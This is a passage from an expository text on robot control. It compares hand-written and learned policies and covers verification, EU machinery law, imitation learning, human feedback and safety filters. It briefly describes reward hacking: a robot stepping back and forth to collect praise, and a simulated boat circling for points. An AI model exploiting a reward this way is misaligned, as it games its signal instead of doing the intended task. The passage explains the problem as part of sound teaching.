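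Reading the code does not reveal every fault. In a narrow corner, a Roomba that followed only the four-line table could hit the wall on its left and spin right, then hit the wall on its right and spin left, and continue until the battery ran out. Each line is sensible, but none covers corners, so the designer would discover this only by watching the robot. The fix might be a new state that counts recent collisions. Friction between ball and carpet also affects when the soccer robot should stop intercepting the ball and kick it, so nobody can tell from the code alone whether the present setting suits a particular carpet.

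A readable rule may also take its input from a component that is not readable. For example, the rule "stop if a person is within 1 m" may use a distance that a neural network estimates from camera images. If the robot fails to stop, the log may show that the network estimated 1.4 m when the person was 0.6 m away, but the developer cannot read the cause of that error from the network's weights. She could raise the threshold to 2 m, but the robot would then often stop needlessly. If she adds training images instead, she is correcting a learned component and has to retest it.

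### What people can read or prove of a learned policy

Learning can produce a readable policy. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train decision trees for Overcooked-AI, a computer game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. Learning algorithms usually improve a policy through many tiny adjustments, which is difficult with yes-or-no tests. The researchers therefore started with tests that give graded answers and used a technique that turns each into a yes-or-no test on one quantity while still letting the algorithm adjust it. Large trees were easier to train, so the researchers trained those first, then removed branches that no situation could reach or that repeated earlier tests. The finished trees for two kitchens had only two and three endings.

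These trees performed worse than neural networks. With the partners they had trained with, they scored about 315 and 171 points in the two kitchens, compared with about 403 and 295 for the networks. Each branch also ends in probabilities for several actions, so a reader can't be sure which action will come next. Trees with fixed actions would have been easier to understand, but they did not train as well. The trees were so small partly because people had written much of the system by hand. The trees' inputs were facts such as what each cook was holding, and a planner worked out the steps for each action, such as "get an onion".

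More recently, researchers have had a language model write the tree. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the model describes two decision trees in words, one to infer what the human partner is doing and one to choose the agent's action. A second prompt turns the description into a Python function. The model then revises the tree using earlier versions and their scores. A programmer can read and edit the resulting function, but she may need time to understand it because she did not write it.

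If the policy is a neural network, an engineer may still be able to prove something about it. Neural-network verification means proving that a trained network's output stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs. Take a tiny network with one input e, between −1 and 1, and two units:

h₁ = max(0, 4e + 4)

h₂ = max(0, 4e + 2)

u = h₁ − h₂

Suppose u is a force and the engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 5 N. A quick method finds the range of each unit separately. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 8 and h₂ between 0 and 6, so the method shows only that u lies between −6 and 8, which does not prove the 5 N limit.

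An exact method checks each combination of active and inactive units. When both are active, u = (4e + 4) − (4e + 2) = 2. When only h₁ is active, e is at most −0.5 and u = 4e + 4 lies between 0 and 2. At e = −1 both units give 0, and no input activates h₂ alone. The force therefore never exceeds 2 N.

Two units have at most four combinations, but 64 units can have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Verification programs rule out many combinations without checking each one, but verifying a large network can still be impractical. The energy proof for the cart took one line and covered every mass.

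To prove that the robot stays inside a marked area, the engineer needs more than a limit on the network's output. She must also combine the network with a model of the dynamics, as she does for a hand-written policy. If the input is a camera image, she must also specify the range of images that the proof covers. She can do this for small changes in brightness, but nobody has a formula for "every image that contains a person". The hand-written stopping rule has the same problem if its distance reading comes from a camera and a network.

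### Do readable policies help people?

Paleja and colleagues tested their trees on 50 people, in five groups of ten. Each person played four rounds in each kitchen with a computer-controlled cook. In four groups, the learned tree controlled the cook. Between rounds, the first group could edit the tree by adding tests or changing actions, with a limit of 16 endings. For the second group, an algorithm retrained the tree for five minutes, and then the players saw the result. The third group could only look at the tree, which did not change, and the fourth never saw it. In the fifth group, a neural network controlled the cook.

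In one kitchen, where the partners could either cooperate or work separately, people who edited the tree scored significantly higher than people who only looked at it. Looking at the tree had no measurable benefit over not seeing it. Scores improved over the four rounds for the people who edited the tree and for the group whose tree the algorithm retrained. The group with the neural network scored highest, but its lead over the editing group could have been due to chance.

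In the other kitchen, a barrier forced the partners to pass things to each other. No group improved significantly, and the neural network did better than the tree in all four of the tree's groups. However, a few people who edited the tree beat the network group's best score in the last two rounds.

The editor did not suit everyone. People who already knew decision trees improved more in the kitchen where cooperation was optional. The editor's usability ratings averaged 58 but ranged from below 35 to above 75. These results weaken the case for end-user programming as a way to avoid needing programmers, at least with this editor and about an hour's experience.

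Paleja and colleagues also report that every approach did worse than a simple hand-written strategy in the kitchen with optional cooperation, which they call a critical negative result for learning. Two scripted cooks scored 408 points there when they shared ingredients and 306 when they worked separately. But the 408 points came from two scripts following the same plan, without a person. The score shows that a better strategy existed, but people might not have reached it with a scripted partner either.

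*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two earlier experiments on whether explanations help while a task is under way. The robot was simulated in the game Minecraft and followed hand-designed decision trees, each with four endings. In the first experiment, 48 people watched it play and answered questions every two minutes. They understood its current decisions better when the screen showed either a short phrase about what it was doing or the tree with the active branch highlighted, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next.

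Another 30 people built a house with the robot as fast as they could. The 13 slower players, whom the researchers called novices, finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but the tree did not help them. The 17 faster players took longer with an explanation, and longer still when it showed more of the policy. Even so, participants on the whole rated the robot more intelligent when they could see its tree.

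These differences need confirmation because the groups were small and the researchers divided the players into novices and experts after looking at how fast they built alone. Neither study used a physical robot. Together they suggest that a readable policy is more useful in the slow feedback loop, where someone has time to study and edit it, than in the fast one, where reading it takes attention away from the job. A user's liking for a transparent robot is also poor evidence that she works better with it.

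### Making a robot easier to predict

People who cannot read the code, or have no time to, must rely on the robot's movements to understand it. *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical robot waiter that serves two booths. Customers expect it to drive between two tables, but it cannot get through and goes around them. They will find the detour odd even if it is the best possible route and the robot's program is entirely hand-written.

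The researchers measure this oddness as the distance between the robot's plan and the closest plan that the observer expects:

inexplicability = minimum over expected plans p of distance(robot's plan, p)

In other settings, a robot can reduce this score by taking a longer route that people expect. Here the expected route is impossible, so the designer instead adds two barriers to the restaurant that let customers see why the robot goes around. The barriers are similar to a factory fixture, except that they make the robot more predictable to people, while a fixture makes the workpiece more predictable to the robot. Such changes can go too far, since a caged robot would be perfectly predictable but unable to serve anyone.

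The owner pays for barriers once, but the robot's odd behaviour may disturb people on every trip. Suppose the restaurant loses 5 points of goodwill the first time a customer sees a detour, and each later detour loses it 10% less than the one before because she gets used to them. However often she returns, the total loss stays below 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 points. If she were the only customer, barriers with a price equivalent to 60 points would not be worth building. But if 100 new customers each see one detour, the restaurant loses 500 points. The case for changing the surroundings is therefore strongest where the robot repeats its tasks in front of people who haven't seen it before.

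### Safety functions in law and standards

Manufacturers who sell in the European Union have a legal reason to keep learning out of a robot's safety functions, which protect people by, for example, stopping an arm when someone opens a gate. The main law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Later changes to the rules on AI have not moved that date, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, by the testing company Intertek.

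An outside body must assess whether products in six higher-risk categories meet the requirements. According to the European Parliament's summary, two of the categories involve learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions, and the other covers machinery with such systems built in. On this wording, a hand-written stopping rule belongs to neither category, even if a learned policy controls the arm's ordinary movements.

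The regulation does not define "self-evolving", as the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term could cover only systems that keep learning after deployment, or it could also cover networks whose weights are fixed after training, as they are in most machine learning in use. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning better. But a network with fixed weights can be just as hard to check, so a manufacturer cannot safely assume that freezing the weights removes the need for outside assessment.

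The rules changed again on 27 July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the high-risk requirements in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add those requirements to the machinery rules through secondary legislation, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the changes. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says that, in principle, a manufacturer will then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

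The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that, until the official European standards appear, manufacturers must still assess risks using current technical standards and take account of the state of science and technology.

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition sets out more explicitly than the previous one how safety functions must perform, and it incorporates guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, which used to be in a separate document. Hard-coded safety functions must also meet such requirements. The manufacturer of an arm with a one-line stopping rule still has to show that the gate switch, wiring and brakes will work when someone opens the gate.

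## What people tell a learning robot, and what they can see of its learning

An engineer can make a hand-coded robot stop further from people by changing one number in its stopping rule. A learned policy usually has no such number, so she has to show the robot what she wants or judge what it does, and an algorithm has to infer what she wants from that. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari et al., 2022) explains that a teacher can demonstrate the task, correct the robot while it works, rate its actions or say which of two attempts was better. Choosing between two attempts is easier than demonstrating the task, but it gives the algorithm much less information.

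### Copying a demonstration

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn from demonstrations. A person steers the robot through the task while a program records the sensor readings and her action at every step. An algorithm then fits a policy that predicts her action from the readings.

Suppose the finished policy chooses the wrong action 1% of the time in the situations she demonstrated. A run of 100 steps should contain about one mistake, but only if the robot stays in those situations. A wrong turn causes distribution shift, as it did for the lane-keeping car off the centre of its lane, so the 1% error rate no longer applies.

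In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is wrong too. Let ε be the error rate and T the number of steps. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with a probability of at most ε each time, and it can spoil at most T steps. The expected number of spoiled steps is therefore at most

ε × T × T = εT²

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives this bound and notes that in some tasks the loss does grow with the square of T. The table compares the bound, for ε = 0.01, with the expected loss of a robot that never recovers from a mistake and of one that recovers at once.

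| Steps in the run | Bound εT² | Never recovers | Recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |

Doubling the run from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the loss for the robot that never recovers. At 100 steps, the bound guarantees nothing because it allows every step to be wrong.

### Correcting the robot's own attempts

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a policy on her examples. The robot then runs this policy, and the expert gives the action she would have taken in each state it reaches. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes her job as deciding whether she agrees with the robot's action and, if not, what it should have done. The algorithm adds her answers to all the earlier examples, retrains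 the policy and repeats the process. The training data therefore come to include states the robot reaches through its own mistakes.

With enough rounds, the expected extra loss is at most uTε plus a constant, where u is the most extra loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If she can correct a mistake immediately, u is 1. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is then 1, compared with 100 for plain copying, leaving out the constant. If recovery takes five steps, the bound is about 5. In tasks where even the expert can't undo a mistake, such as dropping a glass, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than that of plain copying.

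The comparison between 100 and 1 also assumes the same ε for both methods. For copying, ε is the error rate in the situations the expert encounters, while for DAgger it is the error rate in those the robot gets itself into, which may be harder to learn.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain copying can do better than the older analysis implied. They train the policy to give the expert's action a high probability, instead of just counting wrong guesses. The number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss then grows in proportion to the task's length, T. Doubling the length doubles the number needed, whereas the older analysis implied it would quadruple.

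This result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the same policy applies at every time step, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly. Under these assumptions, correcting the robot's attempts has no general advantage over copying. But people rarely act so consistently, and Foster and colleagues prove that growth with T² can be unavoidable when the expert's actions vary. They also accept that corrections probably help in practice, for reasons current theory is too coarse to explain.

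With DAgger, a human expert has to label 36,000 decisions for an hour of driving if the robot makes ten a second, and she has to do so without feeling how the robot responds. It is easier for her to watch the robot, take the controls when something goes wrong and hand them back afterwards. The program then trains on what she did. If she steers for 2% of the hour, she supplies only 72 seconds of control.

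When a person takes control from a robot, an algorithm can infer that her actions suit the states in which she took them. Some algorithms also infer that the robot's last actions before the takeover were wrong and that everything she let pass was acceptable. These two inferences are risky because a person needs time to notice a problem. If an arm that takes ten actions a second starts to drift and she reacts one second later, ten bad actions may count as approved. Her recovery shows how to bring the arm back, but not how to keep it from drifting.

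As the robot improves, the person supervising it has to watch longer for each correction she makes. If she takes over every two minutes, she makes 30 corrections in an hour. Once takeovers are two hours apart, she may no longer be paying attention when one is needed.

### What people mean by a reward

Someone who can't steer the robot can still press a button for "good" or "bad". The algorithm may treat these signals as rewards and maximise their total, or it may treat each one as a judgement of what the robot has just done. Studies of human teachers mostly support the second interpretation.

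In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The participants could teach Sophie only by moving a slider to send a reward between −1 and 1, either for the whole situation or for a particular object. Sophie learned with the same kind of look-up table as the cart, in a kitchen with about 10,000 states.

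The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but many players used them as guidance. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had done nothing useful with it yet, so the player must have meant "use this next". The algorithm had no way to use a reward as guidance and applied it to Sophie's last action instead. Suppose every value in the table is 0, and Sophie has just put down the eggs when a player gives the bowl a reward of 1. With her learning rate of 0.3, the value of putting down the eggs rises to 0.3, and the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0.

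The players also favoured praise, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right. Some believed that she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that players may also have thought criticism had no effect, because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

All but one of the 18 succeeded in teaching the task, so the algorithm could tolerate a lot of misunderstanding. But praise without criticism can be a problem when an algorithm maximises total reward. For example, a robot might start five steps from its charging dock, with a teacher who gives it 1 point for every step towards the dock and nothing for a step away. Training ends when it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.99, driving straight to the dock is worth 4.9 points, while stepping forwards and backwards for ever is worth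 about 50. If the teacher also subtracts a point for every step away, stepping back and forth is worth only 0.5, so the robot drives to the dock.

MacGlashan and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle and cite earlier research in which it often appeared. The simulated boat that circled for points had the same kind of fault.

### Feedback that depends on the robot's habits

MacGlashan and colleagues also tested whether people's judgement of an action depends on how the robot usually behaves. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that didn't cross any green squares. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green, some saw an "alright" dog that took a detour, and the rest saw a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. After each step,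 participants rated it from −50 to 50.

| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Average rating for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Across the green squares | +9.8 |
| Detour | −18.3 |
| Shortest permitted route | −10.8 |

People who had seen the bad dog tended to reward the step and the others tended to punish it, although it was identical each time. An algorithm that treats every rating as a fixed fact about the action would receive contradictory information.

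MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the robot usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, as in the cart's table, and V(s) is the average value of the robot's present behaviour in that state. Suppose crossing the green is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The detour then has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −4 for the good dog. The measured ratings fit this only partly. People who had already seen the detour twice should have rated it near 0, but they gave it the lowest average rating. (The difference between them and the group with the good dog was not significant.)

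Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses each signal f to adjust the policy's weights θ directly:

change in θ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and ∇π is the direction of weight change that makes that action more likely. Praise therefore raises the probability and criticism lowers it. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for frequent actions receiving more signals. If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, the algorithm settles on a policy that no small change would improve. In practice she has to guess the robot's usual behaviour from watching it, so her feedback only approximates the advantage.

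The algorithm must also match each signal to the action she meant. People respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, and the TurtleBot trained with COACH chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH therefore credited each signal to the action six steps earlier. It also gave older actions some credit, multiplying the amount by 0.95 for each further step back, which left about 21% after a second. For an especially strong reward, the multiplier was 0.9999, which left 99.7% after a second, so one press could reward a whole manoeuvre.

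The trainer used the strong reward in a technique from animal training. After teaching the robot to follow a pink ball, the trainer used the ball to lead the robot to a cylinder and gave the strong reward when it arrived. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. Nobody had to code the manoeuvre, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the algorithm would use the signals.

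### Choosing between two attempts

A person may not know whether to rate a robot's handover of a cup 6 or 7, but know at once which of two handovers she prefers. To learn from such preferences, an algorithm needs a model of how her choices depend on the reward she has in mind.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a common model in which people choose a motion with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward R. For a choice between two attempts, A and B, the probability of choosing A is e^R(A) divided by e^R(A) + e^R(B), which simplifies to

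P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If R(A) is 3 and R(B) is 2, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. It rises to about 95% if the difference is 3, and is 50% if the rewards are equal. The model therefore allows for occasional mistakes, especially when the attempts are about equally good.

The algorithm infers the rewards from her choices. Suppose it starts with R(A) = R(B) = 0 and she chooses A. The model gave that choice a probability of 50%, so the algorithm raises R(A) and lowers R(B) by a fraction of the remaining 50%. If the fraction is one half, the rewards become 0.25 and −0.25, and the predicted probability of choosing A rises to 62%. If she chooses A again, the change is smaller because the model gave that choice a higher probability.

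Each choice reveals very little. Picking out one preferred attempt from 1,000 takes at least ten yes-or-no answers, since nine can distinguish only 512 possibilities. If handover A was both faster and smoother, her choosing it doesn't show which of the two she cared about. Because only the difference between R(A) and R(B) matters, adding 10 to both changes nothing, so the algorithm can't distinguish two good attempts from two terrible ones.

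Once the algorithm has an estimate of the reward function R, it usually trains a policy to maximise that estimate. The policy may learn motions that score highly only because the estimate is wrong about them. If the person giving feedback then compares those motions with ordinary ones, her choices can correct the estimate, but only if she notices what is wrong with the motions.

### What people see in a learning robot

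With each of these signals, the teacher responds to what she thinks the robot knows. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people to watch a learner without teaching it, so that their feedback could not affect what they saw.

Nine people watched a simulated character learn to cross a frozen lake and said aloud what they thought was happening. Many of their 264 statements were about the character's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned. Some statements described things that were not in the program. For example, one observer thought the character was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although safety was not part of the reward.

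In a larger study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots. One learned to clean up dirt without breaking vases, and the other learned to push a box of medicine across a table. Each person saw both robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and answered questions about the same four themes, which produced 816 responses. People's estimates of the robots' progress rose as the robots improved. Remarks that a robot lacked knowledge were common in the early videos and had almost disappeared by the last ones.

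People can therefore follow the broad course of learning from behaviour alone. The study is weaker evidence that they naturally think in these four themes, because its questions named each theme, and someone who has to answer "What goals do you think the robot has?" will probably name a goal.

Observers are worse at recognising learning when the robot is not yet succeeding. *Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) examined the same responses and found that people often mistook exploration for aimlessness. One wrote, "The robot is not learning here at all." Others saw a mistake after a success and concluded that the robot had lost what it knew. A teacher who misreads the robot in either way may interrupt useful practice or change a method that is working.

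A robot can learn without visibly changing its behaviour because, as with the cart, information spreads backwards through its table slowly. The first time it reaches the exit and earns a reward of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the value of the last step from 0 to 0.1, but the robot may wander through the rest of the room as before.

### Robots that show what they have learned

*Grounding Insight* proposes to make these hidden changes visible. At each step, the program calculates how far the result differed from its expectation:

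δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The "Insight" signal is the average absolute value of δ over the last five steps. When the robot first reaches the exit, δ is 1 − 0 = 1. The next time, it is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and it keeps shrinking as the robot's estimate of the reward approaches 1. A designer could show the signal as a light or an expression on the robot's face.

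In simulations of the cleaning robot, the signal had high peaks during the first 2,400 steps, before the rewards visibly improved, so it could help a teacher who thinks nothing is happening. The signal faded as the policy settled, except around the vases, which the robot hit too rarely to learn their full penalty.

But Hilpert and colleagues haven't yet tested whether teachers understand it or teach better with it. A large δ shows only that the outcome differed from the robot's prediction. If a faulty sensor produced rewards at random, the signal would stay high and look like continuous learning.

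### Robots that ask

Merker and colleagues' robot tells the teacher what her demonstrations have left unclear. For example, a teacher might show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table with a laptop on it. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from the laptop varies between 10 and 60 cm. She may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

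Demonstrations alone cannot settle this. In the researchers' model, the influence of each feature, such as distance from the laptop, depends on the product βθ, where θ is how much she cares about the feature and β is how carefully she attended to it. If the product is near zero, either θ or β could be near zero.

The program therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely, after a language model has removed those unlikely to matter, such as the distance from an apple. Features differ in how much variation counts as wide, so the program compares each feature's variation with that in simulated demonstrations where people did or did not pay attention to it. The robot then says which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. The algorithm estimates the reward using the new demonstrations for that feature and the old ones for the rest.

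The researchers tried this with 12 people and a real Franka arm. All the participants knew the four aims, which were to keep the mug upright, keep it close to the table, and keep it away from the laptop and from people. Each gave extra demonstrations after three kinds of request:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in the quality of the learned reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
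| Carried out its present policy | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The scale runs from 0 for the worst test motion to 1 for the best, so the gain is only about 2% of the range. Still, extra demonstrations made the reward slightly worse unless the robot said what they were for. Watching the robot's own attempt did not help, which suggests that people couldn't tell from its motion which feature it had got wrong.

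The study's design favoured the explanation in two ways. The explanation always named the right feature, so the experiment did not test what happens when the robot's self-diagnosis is wrong. The algorithm could also give extra weight to the named feature, but only in the explanation condition, because it had no information elsewhere about what the person was attending to.

### Corrections with side effects

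Even when the algorithm uses a teacher's signal as the teacher intended, correcting the robot's behaviour in one case can make it worse in others. Suppose a robot's speed is w × d, where d is its distance from the nearest obstacle and training has set w to 0.5. It passes a child at a distance of 1 m and a speed of 0.5 m/s. The teacher wants 0.3 m/s, so the algorithm changes w to 0.3. The robot now also moves more slowly near chairs and walls. At 2 m from any obstacle, its speed falls from 1 m/s to 0.6 m/s. A programmer could have added a rule for children only. A larger network can learn to treat children and chairs differently, but only if its training data distinguish between them.

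A robot can also forget things it learned earlier while it learns something new. MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats each feedback signal as an example of how good an action is. While learning to drive to the cylinder, the robot trained with TAMER forgot part of what it had learned about the ball, and the trainer had to reteach that part.

In a test designed to expose the problem, rewarding the robot for a correct action made it switch to the wrong one. The trainer used many quick rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, and also taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The robot had treated the reward as a new example of what staying was worth. Suppose staying had a value of 5 after the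 quick rewards, and driving had a value of 4. A single reward of 1 would lower the value of staying to 3, the average of 5 and 1, so driving would now have the higher value. COACH avoids this particular fault because praise always makes the action more likely.

DAgger partly protects against forgetting because it retrains on all the old examples along with the new ones. The developer must still test old tasks after each correction.

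### A robot tutor taught by its supervisor

Trial and error is especially unsuitable for a robot that works with people. In *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) point out that simulators can't reproduce human behaviour well enough to train such a robot, so it would have to make its mistakes on real people. People who lose trust in the robot often don't regain it. Hand-written safety limits can prevent a collision but can't rule out every discouraging remark.

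Senft and colleagues had a person supervise a robot that helped children aged 8 to 10 with a touchscreen game about what animals eat. The robot could encourage a child, repeat a rule or move an animal towards its food. At first the supervisor chose every action on a tablet. The robot soon began to suggest actions, which she could confirm, cancel or replace. If she did nothing, the robot carried out its suggestion after a short delay. The program learned from her choices.

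She taught the robot for a little over three hours, during sessions with 25 children. She didn't know how the algorithm worked. The robot then ran on its own with another 25 children, and a third group of 25 had a robot that only gave the initial instructions.

On its own, the robot used the same kinds of action as she had, with similar timing, though it used some more or less often. For example, it had learned how long after a feeding to congratulate a child, which would be difficult to write down as a rule. Children with the supervised or independent robot discovered more correct pairs of animal and food than children with the passive one, but did no better on tests of what they had learned. The average gain, adjusted for what each child already knew, was 0.11 with the supervised robot, 0.14 with the independent one and 0.12 with the passive one.

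The supervisor's measured workload did not fall either. She accepted and rejected about as many suggestions in the last sessions as in the first, although she felt the work had become easier. The robot made suggestions too often for her to consider each one. She noted in her diary that it "was often suggesting good things but I was auto-skipping them". Some of her rejections therefore did not reflect the quality of the suggestion, and a suggestion she overlooked could go ahead as if she had approved it.

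People who can't program can thus teach a robot behaviour they could not specify, within limits that engineers set. Here, the engineers had already chosen the 210 measurements the program used and the 655 actions it could choose from. Senft and colleagues also admit that a hand-designed policy, or even a random one, might have done as well as the learned one. To find out whether learning was worthwhile, they would need to compare the learned policy with one that a programmer had written after spending the same three hours with the supervisor.

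## Combining hand-written and learned parts

The tutor robot already combined hand-written and learned parts, because engineers fixed its actions and it learned only to choose among them. Many robots combine the two in a similar way, and which parts are hand-written determines what people can later read and correct. A learned part may interpret sensor data for a hand-written program, correct the actions of a hand-written controller, or choose the actions itself under a hand-written rule that can overrule it.

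### Learned perception with hand-written action

A neural network can turn a camera image into a few quantities, such as the position and angle of a box, which a hand-written program or planner then uses to calculate the robot's movements. This suits variational automation, where the job stays the same but the objects vary. Chen and colleagues built a library of 51 skills for such tasks, including 15 perception skills built on trained networks and eight skills that calculate the arm's path.

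A person can read the rules for action and the quantities that the network passes to them. After a failure, she can compare the reported position with the true one to tell whether to repair the network or the rules. Xie and colleagues traced failed runs in their benchmark to the earliest cause they could identify. When the robot sorted separate tools, perception caused 38% of the failures, grasping 51% and motion 11%. Better perception could therefore help with tool sorting, but it would barely help with the harder cable task, where motion caused nearly all the failures.

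To correct the network itself, she usually has to add images and retrain it. Some newer perception models also accept a written description of what to look for, so she can correct them much faster. If a robot keeps gripping a frying pan by the rim, she can change the description from "pan" to "pan handle". She still has to test the new description, because she can't tell from the words what the network will mark in the next image.

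### A learned correction to a hand-written action

A robot can also add a learned action to a hand-written one:

a = a_hand(s) + a_learned(s)

The hand-written part produces most of the robot's action from the first run, and the algorithm learns only what to add in each state s. With k = 8 and c = 8, friction of 0.4 N could stop the cart 5 cm short of its mark. If the algorithm learns to add 0.3 N towards the mark as the cart slows down, the cart can stick only where the two pushes together are too weak to move it, which means 8x + 0.3 ≤ 0.4. It therefore stops within 1.25 cm of the mark.

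If the engineer limits the learned part to 0.3 N in either direction, she can also calculate a limit on the cart's final error without reading the network's weights. Even if training goes wrong and the network pushes the cart away from the mark, the unwanted force, including friction, is at most 0.7 N. The term −kx overcomes that force at any distance greater than 0.7/8 = 0.0875 m, or 8.75 cm.

She can still read and edit the formula, and she can log the size of the learned correction. The log may reveal a fault that doesn't show in the robot's behaviour. For example, if the correction grows from 0.1 N to 0.3 N over a few months while the cart keeps stopping in the right place, a wheel bearing may be wearing out. But if she changes k, she has to retest the correction, because the algorithm learned it for the old formula.

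The gain from adding a learned part may be small if the hand-written part is already good. Krinner and colleagues' aerodynamic correction changed their racing drone's equations of motion rather than its commands. It saved only 0.03 s a lap, compared with 0.26 s from rewriting the objective by hand.

The part underneath can also be a learned policy, though then neither part is readable. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) cites a 2025 method called PLD, which uses reinforcement learning to correct a vision-language-action model and then trains the model on the results. It succeeded in 99% of trials on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks for such models.

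### A hand-written safety filter

With a safety filter, the learned policy outputs an action and a hand-written rule checks it before the motors receive it. If the action is unsafe, the rule substitutes a safe one.

Suppose there is a wall at the end of the cart's track, and a learned policy chooses an action ten times a second. Braking with 8 N slows the 2 kg cart by 4 m/s every second, so from a speed v it stops within v²/8 metres. The filter allows an action only if the cart could still stop before the wall afterwards. Otherwise it applies the brakes. For a cart that is 25 cm from the wall and moving towards it at 1 m/s, the calculation looks like this:

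| Proposed action | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push 8 N towards the wall | 1.4 m/s | 13 cm | 24.5 cm | brake instead |
| No force | 1.0 m/s | 15 cm | 12.5 cm | allow |
| Brake with 8 N | 0.6 m/s | 17 cm | 4.5 cm | allow |

A cart that starts where it can stop in time will never hit the wall, because the filter allows only actions that leave it able to stop in time. This holds whichever learned policy is used, even one nobody can read. Proving the same thing from the network's weights could be impractical.

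The proof depends on the model. Loaded to a total mass of 8 kg, the cart needs 50 cm to stop from 1 m/s, so a filter written for 2 kg would let it crash. The engineer can write the filter for the heaviest load, but then the empty cart must leave four times as much distance as it needs to stop. Some robots also lack an obvious safe action. A two-legged robot that freezes in mid-step may fall on the person it was avoiding.

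She can read the filter, change its limits and see the effect on the next run. Its log shows which proposals it replaced, but not why the policy made them. If the policy is still learning, the log must also record braking as the action taken. Otherwise the algorithm will attribute the harmless result to the push and learn that driving at walls is safe.

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler safeguard for real robot arms that practised on their own. If an arm crossed a limit on its position or movement, the attempt ended, counted as a failure and triggered a reset. Under these limits, a single robot learned to insert pins almost perfectly in a little over an hour and a half. A policy can therefore learn a precise task within fixed limits, but this result doesn't measure how much damage the limits prevented.

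### How long will hand-written parts be needed?

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that end-to-end models trained on large amounts of data have overtaken the best analytic work in AI. Goldberg agrees and expects the same to happen in robotics, with only the timing uncertain.

He bases his answer on a short calculation. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had collected in less than a year. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to catch up.

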